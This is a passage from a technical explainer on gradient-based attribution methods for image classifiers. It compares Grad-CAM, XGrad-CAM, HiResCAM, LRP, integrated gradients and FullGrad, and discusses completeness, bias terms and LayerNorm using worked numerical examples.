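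The value −2 is also the average score over the four positions where the activation of 4 could be. Averaging the gradients therefore treats the network as if its score did not depend on where in the map the activations are.

Shifting and scaling give the same weight when all gradients in a map are equal, as they always are if the score depends only on the averages. Fu and colleagues prove this for heads that average and then apply a linear layer, where both methods give $w_k/Z$ and the bias stays outside the map. More generally, the two weights agree whenever a map's gradients are uncorrelated with its activations.

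In VGG-16, we can expect a correlation between activations and gradients because of max pooling. The last feature maps have 14 by 14 positions, and the next layer keeps only the maximum of each 2 by 2 window. The backward pass sends a gradient only to the neuron that supplied the maximum, so at least 147 of the 196 neurons in each map have a gradient of zero. Any nonzero gradients are at the highest activation in each window. Suppose a map consists of a single window with activations (4, 0, 0, 0), and the head gives the maximum a weight of 1. The score is 4, and scaling also gives 4, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) to 0.25 and gets a total of 1.

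Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer of a ResNet can cause the same difficulty. The head then includes further convolutions and ReLUs, so the gradients generally differ between positions.

Fu and colleagues derived their weight from two requirements on the map before its ReLU. Each channel's values should add up to the drop in the score when that channel is set to zero, and the values of all channels should add up to the score. They expressed the score of a ReLU network as the sum of gradient times activation over all neurons, plus a remainder from the biases. They then chose the weights that meet both requirements if one ignores this remainder and how removing one channel changes the other channels' terms.

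For VGG-16, the sum of the Grad-CAM map differed from the score by an average of 30.3 percent of the score, compared with 5.1 percent for XGrad-CAM. Both maps leave out the biases, so most of Grad-CAM's gap must come from averaging the gradients without regard to position.

This difference is barely visible in the heat maps. Fu and colleagues took 100 photographs that each contained objects of two classes and asked five people which class a visualization highlighted. They combined each heat map with a more detailed pixel-level method to make it easier to read. The participants answered correctly in about 71 percent of cases for Grad-CAM and 70 percent for XGrad-CAM. A heat map can thus highlight the right object even when its values explain the score poorly.

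### What the final ReLU removes

The sums so far have used the map before its ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map that users see no longer adds up to g(F). In the two-channel example, the ReLU turns (1.875, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125) into (1.875, 0, 0, 0), which raises the total from 1.5 to 1.875. The new total is closer to the score of 2.0 only by coincidence, since the ReLU is unrelated to the missing bias of 0.5.

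The ReLU acts after the sum over channels, so channels that count against the class still affect the map. Channel 2, for example, lowers the value at the first position from 2 to 1.875. The ReLU sets to zero every position where the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that they are interested only in features with a positive influence on the class, and that negative positions probably belong to other classes in the image.

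Because Grad-CAM applies a ReLU, the heat map doesn't show whether the evidence as a whole favors the class. The maps (2, 0, 0, 0) and (2, −4, −4, −4) sum to 2 and −10, but the ReLU turns both into (2, 0, 0, 0). Rescaling for display also removes the absolute size of the positive values.

Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave the class "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, and they concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to such manipulation. But a heat map omits the main fact about the classification if it looks much the same whether the network accepts or rejects the class.

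Users can recover the negative part by negating the gradients and repeating the last two steps. Selvaraju and colleagues do this to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class, and call the result a counterfactual explanation. In the two-channel example, the resulting map is (0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125), and subtracting it from the ordinary map gives the full linear account. Omae always shows both maps for a principal component, on a common color scale, because a component's negative values are as meaningful as its positive ones.

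The usual evidence for the ReLU is that it helps locate objects. In a single-crop version of the localization test, Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. Part of this increase may depend on how they rescaled the maps. They drew the box around positions above 15 percent of the map's maximum. Negative positions fall below that threshold even without a ReLU, unless the software first shifts the whole map upward.

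Success at locating objects is weak evidence for the linear model. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every gradient with its absolute value, the localization error fell slightly, to 58.19 percent, even though the weights no longer fit a linear model of the score, since a channel that lowers the score now counts in its favor. They note that the resulting maps looked somewhat worse and that most ImageNet images contain objects of only one class, so highlighting the wrong class rarely raises the error. Using the largest gradient in each map instead of the mean gave an error of 59.96 percent, almost the same as the standard method.

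## Gradient times activation for single neurons

Before the final ReLU, each value in a Grad-CAM map is a sum over channels, with one term for each neuron at that position. The neuron at position (i,j) of channel k adds $\alpha_k A^k_{ij}$, its activation times the mean gradient of its channel. A more obvious choice would be to multiply the activation by the neuron's own gradient. In a ResNet's last layer the two products are equal, because every neuron in a channel has the same gradient. In other networks they can differ in size and even in sign.

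### Two products for the same neuron

The theorem by Deng and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, their Theorem 6, means that Grad-CAM's value for a neuron is also a gradient times an activation, but the gradient belongs to the linear model g(F) and not to the network. Since g(F) is the sum of the products $\alpha_k A^k_{ij}$ over all neurons, its slope for each neuron is $\alpha_k$ if we hold the weights fixed:

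$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij} = \alpha_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Deng and colleagues conclude from this theorem that Grad-CAM and gradient times input share a mechanism and differ mainly in the layer they use. But the two methods also take gradients of different functions, since gradient times input uses the gradient of the network itself.

A method called HiResCAM uses the network's own gradient at the feature maps. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to skip the averaging step and add up the products directly:

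$$H_{ij} = \sum_k G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}, \qquad G^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

As with Grad-CAM, a ReLU and a rescaling then prepare the map for display.

We can work out exactly how much the averaging changes a channel's total. The mean gradient of the channel is $\alpha_k$ and its mean activation is $F^k$, so

$$\sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}(G^k_{ij}-\alpha_k)(A^k_{ij}-F^k) = Z\,\mathrm{Cov}(G^k, A^k).$$

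Subtracting $F^k$ from every activation does not change the result, because the deviations $G^k_{ij}-\alpha_k$ add up to zero. The covariance is taken over the positions of one map and is positive if the gradient tends to be higher where the activation is higher.

The previous section used a head whose score was the first activation minus the other three. For the map (4, 0, 0, 0), the calculation is:

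| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Product of the two deviations | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

The covariance is 1.5, so Z times the covariance is 6, which equals the difference between 4 and −2. The final ReLU leaves the HiResCAM map unchanged but blanks the Grad-CAM map. A Grad-CAM user would see no evidence for the class, even though the one active neuron supplies the entire score.

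XGrad-CAM, which weights each gradient by the activation at its position, gives every channel the same total as HiResCAM. It still spreads that total over the map in proportion to the activations. With the same head and the map (4, 2, 0, 0), the score is 2, and the three methods give:

- HiResCAM: (4, −2, 0, 0)
- XGrad-CAM: (1.33, 0.67, 0, 0)
- Grad-CAM: (−2, −1, 0, 0)

Only HiResCAM shows that the first neuron raises the score and the second lowers it. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so a method with one weight per channel gives all active neurons in a channel the same sign. Draelos and Carin object to Grad-CAM mainly because a channel's part of the map can therefore only copy the pattern of the feature map or invert it.

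### Channel scores and location scores

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an online article about visualizing networks, divides a layer's activations by neuron, by position or by channel. The same divisions apply to neuron attributions. Summing them over the channels gives one score per position, and these scores form the heat map. Summing them over the positions gives one score per channel.

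Both sums can hide large terms of opposite sign. Suppose a channel has activations (3, 3, 3, 3) and gradients (1, −1, 1, −1). HiResCAM gives the neurons 3, −3, 3 and −3, so the channel's score is zero. Grad-CAM gives every neuron zero, because the gradients cancel in the average. The two totals agree because the activations don't vary, which makes the covariance zero. A ranking by channel score would put this channel at the bottom, even though two of its neurons together add 6 to the class score and the other two subtract 6.

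Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, looked for such cancellation in a ResNet-50. They used integrated gradients with ten steps to calculate every neuron's contribution to the highest class score for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then summed the positive and negative contributions over positions separately. In the early layers the two sums were strongly correlated, so a channel with a large positive sum usually had a large negative sum too. The correlation gradually weakened in later layers.

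They suggest that early channels respond to edges and textures, which are similar at neighboring places, and that the opposing contributions remove this redundancy, much as cells in the retina do. In the last feature maps of a ResNet, every contribution in a channel has the sign of that channel's weight, so one of the two sums is always zero and a single score per channel hides no cancellation. In an early layer, a single score can hide a lot of it.

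Contributions from different channels can still cancel, even in the last layer. A location where one channel contributes 5 and another −4.9 has the same score as a location where a single channel contributes 0.1, so both look unimportant on a heat map.

The same study found that contributions were concentrated in fewer places than activations with all three attribution methods used, including gradient times activation. Grad-CAM's values could not have this property, because it multiplies each channel's whole map by one number, which leaves the spatial pattern equally concentrated. Where contributions within a channel are sparser than its activations, the gradients must differ from place to place, so averaging them discards information.

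### When HiResCAM is exact

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a head that flattens the last feature maps and applies one fully connected layer. Such a head has a separate weight for every neuron:

$$y = b + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}.$$

The gradient of the score with respect to a neuron is then simply its weight, $G^k_{ij} = w^k_{ij}$. Substituting this into the definition of HiResCAM gives

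$$H_{ij} = \sum_k w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j}H_{ij} = y - b.$$

The network adds up the products $w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$ to get the score. A location has a positive value in the map if and only if its neurons together raise the score. Grad-CAM replaces each channel's weights with their mean, so this may not hold for its map.

If the head averages each map before the fully connected layer, HiResCAM produces the same heat map as Grad-CAM and class activation mapping. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either HiResCAM or Grad-CAM when the head has several fully connected layers. HiResCAM therefore has a proven advantage over Grad-CAM only for networks that skip the averaging and have exactly one fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin correctly write that many modern architectures end in a single fully connected layer, but their examples, ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, all average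 first.

With any head, HiResCAM still has the weaker property that its value is zero at positions the head ignores completely, because the gradients there are zero. Grad-CAM lacks this property, as *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrated. The paper used a variant of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 by 14 positions, and permanently set to zero all weights leading from the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The network was then trained on ImageNet and reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 percent. Grad-CAM still highlighted objects in the part of the picture that could not affect the score.

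Taimeskhanov and colleagues blame the single weight per channel, which several successors of Grad-CAM also use, including XGrad-CAM; HiResCAM is the exception among the methods they examined. They also prove a result for a small untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer, half of whose weights are zero. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including the half that the network cannot use. Much of this comes from the final ReLU, because with random weights the sum before it is as likely to be negative as positive, and setting the negative values to zero leaves a positive average. The experiment with the trained network is therefore more worrying.

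The converse of HiResCAM's property is false, because the value at a position can be zero even when the head uses that position. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section is a counterexample at x = 2.

The masked network also shows that a position in the last feature maps corresponds only loosely to a place in the picture. The researchers cut off nine of 14 rows, or 64 percent of the map, but this stopped only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 percent of the picture, from affecting the network's output. Neurons in the remaining five rows respond to pixels far below their place in the grid. When software enlarges a map to the size of the image, it puts each value over a small patch, but the neurons behind that value may depend on a much larger area. HiResCAM's guarantee covers positions in the feature maps, so Draelos and Carin overstate it when they describe it as covering locations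 within the image.

### The comparison on PASCAL VOC 2012

Draelos and Carin tested how much the averaging matters in practice, using networks on which the two methods can differ. They took the convolutional layers of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, both pretrained on ImageNet, and left out the global average pooling. They then added a convolutional layer with 512 feature maps, followed by one fully connected layer. They trained these variants on 7,087 photographs, using only the names of the objects in each picture as labels. They tested them on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set, which has 1,449 images, 20 classes, and outlines of the objects.

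They measured correctness by the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between a method's map and the locations the network used. The mean distance for HiResCAM was zero for every class. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance per class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes on the DenseNet variant.

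That zero holds by construction, because on these networks the locations that the network used are by definition the HiResCAM map. The distances for Grad-CAM are still informative, because they confirm that gradients in trained networks differ enough within a map to change the explanation. But they measure how much the two formulas disagree, and only the proof establishes which formula is right.

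The outlines of the objects favored Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin turned each map into a region by applying a threshold, choosing the best one separately for each method, class and network. They then calculated the region's overlap with the outlined object, as a percentage of the area that the two cover together:

| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Classes with higher overlap for HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
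| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 20 |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4 | 28.9 | 9 of 20 |

Human judgements followed the same pattern. For 250 pairs of an image and a class, crowd workers saw the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for the ResNet variant side by side, without knowing which method had produced which. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, giving 3,750 judgements. They more often called the Grad-CAM map smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, 71 percent of answers named Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger and 14 percent named HiResCAM's. Potted plants were the clearest exception, with 22 percent naming Grad-CAM's and 68 percent naming HiResCAM's.

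Draelos and Carin do not count any of this in Grad-CAM's favor. An explanation should show what the network used, and a network may recognize a train by the tracks or a boat by the water. A faithful map then highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. Scoring explanations by overlap assumes that the network uses the object, which is often what the user wants to check. They suggest instead that once a method is known to be exact for a network, low overlap is evidence that the network relies on the background.

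This argument is sound, and their data support it. On these networks the HiResCAM map shows the actual calculation of the score, yet people still found the other map more focused on the object. They attribute this to averaging, which puts more emphasis on a few strongly weighted feature maps that happen to cover more of the object. The evidence for this mechanism is thin because it comes from one image that they worked through step by step.

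They go too far in saying that only a proof can establish whether a method is faithful. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested Grad-CAM without a proof, by building a network that could not use part of the image. No proof exists for heads with several fully connected layers, so such tests are the only option there.

### Gradient times input and relevance propagation

HiResCAM is the same as gradient times input when it is applied to the pixels instead of a hidden layer. It is also closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the class score down through the network layer by layer. In ε-LRP, each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit's sum. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero.

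Suppose a unit receives 3 from one input, −1 from another and 1 from its bias. The sum is 3, and a ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the unit's output is the class score, ε-LRP assigns 3 and −1 to the inputs and the remaining 1 to the bias. Gradient times input gives the inputs the same values, because the ReLU's slope is 1 here, so each input's attribution is its weight times its value.

Ancona and colleagues prove that this is no accident. They show that ε-LRP equals gradient times input with one change to the chain rule. Wherever the backward pass would use the slope f′(z) of a nonlinearity, ε-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z of its output to its input. For a ReLU, both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Four conditions are necessary for the proof:

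- All nonlinearities are ReLUs.
- The bias terms receive their part of the relevance, as in the example.
- The constant ε is small enough to neglect.
- The network doesn't multiply activations with one another, as some recurrent networks do.

The two methods give different results with other nonlinearities. For the hyperbolic tangent at z = 2, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48. The ratio here is the average slope between 0 and z, so ε-LRP comes closer to integrated gradients. The difference is larger for the sigmoid near z = 0, because the sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01, its slope is 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoids and concentrated most of the attribution on a few features.

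The proof doesn't depend on whether the inputs are pixels or activations, so it also applies to a head on its own. In VGG-16, which has only ReLUs and max pooling above its last feature maps, running ε-LRP down to these maps and summing the results over the channels would give the HiResCAM map before its ReLU. Grad-CAM matches these methods only when averaging the gradients makes no difference.

### What a hidden layer changes

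Multiplying by the gradient has a poor reputation for pixels. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were often wrong about whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, which made the heat maps noisy. Adebayo and colleagues objected that gradient times input gives convincing pictures even for networks with random weights, a concern Draelos and Carin take seriously. Multiplying by the image puts the object's outlines into the explanation, whatever the gradient is.

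Late feature maps avoid much of this. Only a few layers lie between them and the score, so the gradient passes through fewer nonlinear steps. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the sign of a product depends on the gradient alone. For pixels, the sign also depends on how the software scaled the image. Draelos and Carin add that HiResCAM doesn't multiply by the raw image. But this defense works only for late layers, because early feature maps often still look like an edge drawing of the image.

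The choice of layer may therefore matter more than the formula. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) argues that it is unfair to compare Grad-CAM at the last layer with other methods at the pixels, because Grad-CAM then explains only a fraction of the network. Applying the methods to the same layer removed some of the apparent differences between them.

### The case for averaging

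A single neuron's gradient is unreliable if it changes with every small change in the activations. Melander and colleagues decided against gradient times activation as their standard method because it is prone to noisy fluctuations. One remedy is to average the gradients over a map. If every gradient in a 14 by 14 map were the same true value plus independent noise, averaging over the 196 positions would reduce the noise by a factor of 14. But the differences between positions may be part of how the head works. In a head with one fully connected layer, they are never noise, because the gradients are fixed weights.

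Max pooling provides a better argument. Suppose one window of a VGG-16 map contains the activations (4, 3.9, 0, 0), and the head gives the window's maximum a weight of 1. The score is 4, and the three methods divide it as follows:

| Method | Neuron with 4 | Neuron with 3.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| XGrad-CAM | 2.03 | 1.97 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

HiResCAM attributes the whole score to the winning neuron, although removing that neuron would lower the score by only 0.1 because the runner-up would take its place. Grad-CAM treats the two neurons almost equally, which is more accurate, but it accounts for only half the score. XGrad-CAM also treats them almost equally, and it accounts for the whole score. Using one weight per channel helps here, though it caused the error in the masked network.

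Smoothing can also make a noisy method's maps look like Grad-CAM's. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares last-layer Grad-CAM maps with pixel-level gradient-times-input maps blurred with a wide kernel. On VGG19, the two looked alike and concentrated on similar regions, even in images where Grad-CAM missed the object. On a ResNet-152, the blurred maps were still noisier than Grad-CAM's. Blurring therefore explains part of Grad-CAM's clean appearance on some networks, but not all.

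Selvaraju and colleagues offer some evidence that averaged weights also track the network's behavior. They covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in the score with several kinds of heat map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method. Both values are low, and the comparison didn't include the product of each neuron's own gradient and activation, so it doesn't show whether the averaging helped.

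Melander and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, which average gradients over a path rather than over positions. This smooths out local fluctuations without assuming that the head treats all positions alike, but it requires one backward pass for every step along the path.

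## Whether the attributions add up to the score

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the class score, or to its difference from the score at the baseline:

$$\sum_n R_n = y(A) - y(\bar A).$$

Here A is the set of all activations at the chosen layer, $R_n$ is the attribution of the nth activation, and $\bar A$ is the baseline. Ancona and colleagues list "summation to delta" and "efficiency" as other names for this property, and Fu and colleagues call it conservation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treat it as a sanity check and consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

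Gradient times activation gives attributions that add up to the score for some heads but not others, depending on how the score changes when every activation is multiplied by the same factor.

### Heads without biases

Suppose a head contains only weighted sums without biases, ReLUs, and average or max pooling. If we double the input to any of these operations, its output doubles, so the score doubles too. For any factor t > 0,

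$$y(tA) = t\,y(A).$$

Functions with this property are homogeneous of degree one, and Euler's theorem says what their gradients add up to. To prove it, we differentiate both sides with respect to t. The right side becomes y(A), and the chain rule turns the left side into a sum over the activations:

$$\sum_n A_n\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_n}(tA) = y(A).$$

At t = 1, the left side is the sum of gradient times activation, so these products add up exactly to the score wherever the gradient exists. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the same result for whole ReLU networks without biases, with pixels as the inputs.

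Homogeneity also makes the gradient constant along the line from zero to A. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number t preserves the sign of every sum in the head, so the same ReLUs stay active. It also preserves which value is largest in each max-pooling window. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages the gradient along this line, so it gives every neuron the same value as gradient times activation.

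The two methods also agree for linear heads, but here the head can have many layers, and its slopes can differ between images. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this equality to compute integrated gradients with a single forward and backward pass in networks without biases. Integrated gradients otherwise takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

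### What the biases add

Most heads have biases, and doubling only the activations then no longer doubles the score. But we can treat each bias as one more input to the head. If the activations and the biases all double, the score doubles, so Euler's theorem applies to both together:

$$y = \sum_{k,i,j} A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} + \sum_u b_u\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial b_u}.$$

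The second sum, over all units u above the chosen layer, is the remainder that Fu and colleagues ignored when they derived XGrad-CAM. They prove the formula by induction over the layers, and their published code checks it for any image and class. In the earlier head $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F-1)$, the bias of −1 has a gradient of 3 at F = 2, so it supplies the constant −3 missing from the Grad-CAM model.

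Fu and colleagues measured this remainder on 1,000 images, as a fraction of the score for the class that the network ranked first. The average was small in the last spatial layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. For VGG-16, the sum of the XGrad-CAM map missed the score by 5.1 percent. The remainder accounts for all of this gap, because the sum leaves out only the biases.

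The remainder was large in the shallow layers of VGG-16, probably in part because nearly all of the network's biases come after those layers. By comparison, a ResNet-101 has only one bias per class after its last feature maps.

These results justify ignoring the biases only for late layers and for the predicted class. A lower-ranked class has a lower score, so a remainder of the same size could be a much larger fraction of it. A small remainder can also hide large bias terms of opposite sign, as in this head:

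$$y = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1).$$

When both features are above 1, the gradient is (3, 1) and the two biases inside the ReLUs contribute −2 and 2. The remainder is zero, so both methods add up to the score, but they divide it differently:

| Features | Score | Gradient times value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 16 | 12 and 4 | 10 and 6 |
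| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 4.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 |

Integrated gradients also counts the first part of the line from zero, where the gradient is (1, 3). At (1.5, 1.5), this part is long enough to reverse the ranking. The reversal fits what integrated gradients measures, which is how the score built up from zero, because $x_2$ contributed more of the score of 6. The numbers for integrated gradients come from an example by Srinivas and Fleuret, who find them counterintuitive because the score is more sensitive to $x_1$ at both points.

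### How FullGrad assigns the bias terms

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that no ordinary heat map can solve this problem. A ReLU network is linear in the region around almost any input, and they want the attributions to depend only on that region's linear function. They prove that attributions meeting this requirement cannot, in general, be complete, because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, and D attributions cannot represent them all.

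They give the biases their own attributions. The full gradient consists of the gradient for each input and, for each bias, the gradient multiplied by the bias's value. Both parts are constant within a linear region. By the formula above, multiplying each input gradient by its input and adding all the products and bias terms together gives exactly the score.

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how the full gradient differs from a method that uses a baseline. At x = 2, the score is 1. The full gradient assigns all of it to the constant outside the ReLU, whereas integrated gradients from zero assigns all of it to x. Both sets of attributions add up to the score. They differ because the full gradient describes the function near x = 2, where small changes in x have no effect, while integrated gradients describes the change between x = 0 and x = 2.

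A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a grid like a feature map. FullGrad combines these grids into one picture by taking their absolute values, rescaling them, enlarging them to the size of the image and adding them up over all channels and layers. It also adds a map of gradient times input. The finished picture no longer sums to the score, as the unprocessed terms did. In VGG-16, the biases of the fully connected layers have no position, so they have no natural place on a heat map.

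Batch normalization, which many convolutional networks use between layers, also adds constants. After training, it subtracts a stored average from each channel, which has the same effect as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones, so a calculation that includes only the parameters named "bias" can miss most of the remainder.

### LayerNorm after pooling

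In a network such as ConvNeXt, LayerNorm comes between the averages and the final linear layer. Without its learned scale and bias, it computes

$$\hat F^k = \frac{F^k-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the K pooled features of one image, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we double every pooled feature, the numerator and the denominator both double (ignoring ε), so the score stays the same. The head is now homogeneous of degree zero, y(tF) = y(F). Differentiating with respect to t gives zero on the right, so the products of gradient and value add up to zero, whatever the score is.

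Take pooled features (4, 1, 1) and a final layer with weights (0, 1, 0), so that the score is the second normalized feature. The mean is 2 and the variance is 2, so the normalized features are (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) and the score is −0.71. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) derives the gradient of LayerNorm, which in this notation is

$$\frac{\partial \hat F^k}{\partial F^j} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\delta_{kj} - \frac{1}{K} - \frac{\hat F^k \hat F^j}{K}\right),$$

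with $\delta_{kj}$ equal to 1 if k = j and 0 otherwise. The last term reflects the change in the scale σ. With this term the attributions cancel, and without it they add up to the score:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled feature | 4 | 1 | 1 | |
| Gradient times value | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| The same with the scale held fixed | −0.94 | 0.47 | −0.24 | −0.71 |

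The ordinary gradient is correct here. As long as features 2 and 3 stay at 1, the score is −0.71 for any value of feature 1 above 1, so the score's sensitivity to feature 1 is zero. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of language models, describes the general pattern, in which the gradient of a normalization layer removes the part of any change that points along the (centered) features. Gradient times value measures exactly this part.

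Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated in *XAI for Transformers* that passing attributions back through LayerNorm multiplies their sum by ε/(σ² + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁶ and the variance of 2 in the example, this factor is half a millionth. They fix this by treating the scale as a constant during the backward pass, which takes one extra function call. LayerNorm then becomes a linear operation that subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. If the layers have biases, the attributions add up to the score minus the bias terms, as before.

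Integrated gradients is complete even with LayerNorm, but its values are hard to interpret because they depend noticeably on the constant ε, which has almost no effect on the score. In the example, exact integration from zero gives attributions of −0.94, 2.93 and −2.69 for ε = 10⁻⁶, and −0.94, 2.52 and −2.28 for ε = 10⁻⁵. Both sets add up to −0.71 apart from rounding.

The usual approximation also fails, because nearly all of the change in the score happens very close to zero and 50 evenly spaced steps miss it. Evaluating the gradient at the end of each step gives 0, 1.59 and −1.59, which again add up to zero. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that such instability is unavoidable with a fixed number of steps. On seven vision transformers, its 50-step version of integrated gradients missed the network's output by an average of 6.2. Its correction of FullGrad,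 which also holds the scale fixed, had an error of 0.0.

### What a fixed scale explains

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues for holding the LayerNorm scale fixed when computing gradients in language models. When one component shrinks, LayerNorm amplifies all the others. Ordinary gradients include this compensation, so they underestimate how much the component contributed.

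But the compensation is part of the network. Holding the scale fixed replaces the real head with a linear one that uses this image's scale, much as Grad-CAM replaces the head with g(F). The attributions add up to the score because both heads give this image the same score. The two heads can differ on any other image, and even on this image with one feature removed. For example, setting feature 1 to zero raises the real score from −0.71 to 0.71, a larger change than the fixed scale implies.

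*MambaLIFT* (2026) lets the scale vary. It explains the difference between an image and a reference image, and treats LayerNorm as the product of the centered features and the scale. The change in a product ab splits exactly into two parts:

$$ab - a_0b_0 = \frac{b+b_0}{2}\,(a-a_0) + \frac{a+a_0}{2}\,(b-b_0).$$

This fully accounts for the difference, including the effect of the change in scale, but the result depends on the reference. As the image approaches the reference, the method's multipliers approach the ordinary gradient of LayerNorm.

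### Smooth activation functions

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Doubling z changes Φ(z) too, so GELU is not homogeneous of any degree, and slope times input differs from the output:

| Input z | GELU output | Slope times input |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
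| 3 | 3.00 | 3.04 |

At z = −1, even the sign is wrong. The gap almost disappears for large inputs, where GELU is close to a ReLU. SiLU, another common activation function, behaves similarly.

Srinivas and Fleuret would count the gap as another implicit bias. This restores the sum only by definition, because they count anything the input gradient leaves out as an implicit bias. Mehri and colleagues instead treat Φ(z) as a constant in the backward pass, so that slope times input equals the output. They also show that when a network multiplies two branches, each with complete attributions, the attributions add up to twice the output, so they halve the gradient of each branch.

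An experiment on the vision transformer EVA2-S measured how much each correction matters. Parts of the image were deleted in order of attribution, and the score reflected how strongly the classification deteriorated. Random deletion scored 21.2, and the method with all corrections scored 71.7. Leaving out the correction for the activation function lowered the score only to 71.6, but leaving out the one for LayerNorm lowered it to 49.9. Without any corrections, the score was 48.0. For this network, LayerNorm is therefore a serious problem for gradient-based attributions, while the smooth activation functions hardly matter.

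The same test also suggests that an attribution's usefulness doesn't depend on completeness. Without the bias terms, the attributions no longer add up to the network's score, but the test result fell only to 71.5. The best-performing method, a variant called FullGrad+, isn't complete either. It sums gradient times activation over all layers, even though each layer's products, together with the biases above it, already add up to the network's whole score.

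### One total, many divisions

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is divided. Dividing every score equally among all neurons would be complete too, but would explain nothing. Suppose the score is the smaller of two pooled features, which a ReLU head without biases can compute as $F^1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(F^1 - F^2)$. For features (1, 3) the score is 1, and gradient times value and integrated gradients both assign 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with the Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the features on one at a time, averages each feature's effect over all orders, and assigns one half to each. They admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

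Further requirements narrow the choice of method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that for smooth models, any method that satisfies the common axioms of completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero if the model is linear. The minimum of two features is not smooth where they are equal, and attributions there can differ by as much as half the score.

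Completeness also holds separately at each input. With features (1, 3), the score is 1 and the attributions are 1 and 0. If the first feature increases, the score increases with it only until both reach 3. With features (5, 3), the score is 3 and the attributions are 0 and 3. The attributions are complete at both inputs, but the second pair can't be predicted from the first. *MambaLIFT* therefore calls completeness an accounting property and tests experimentally whether its attributions are faithful when the input changes.

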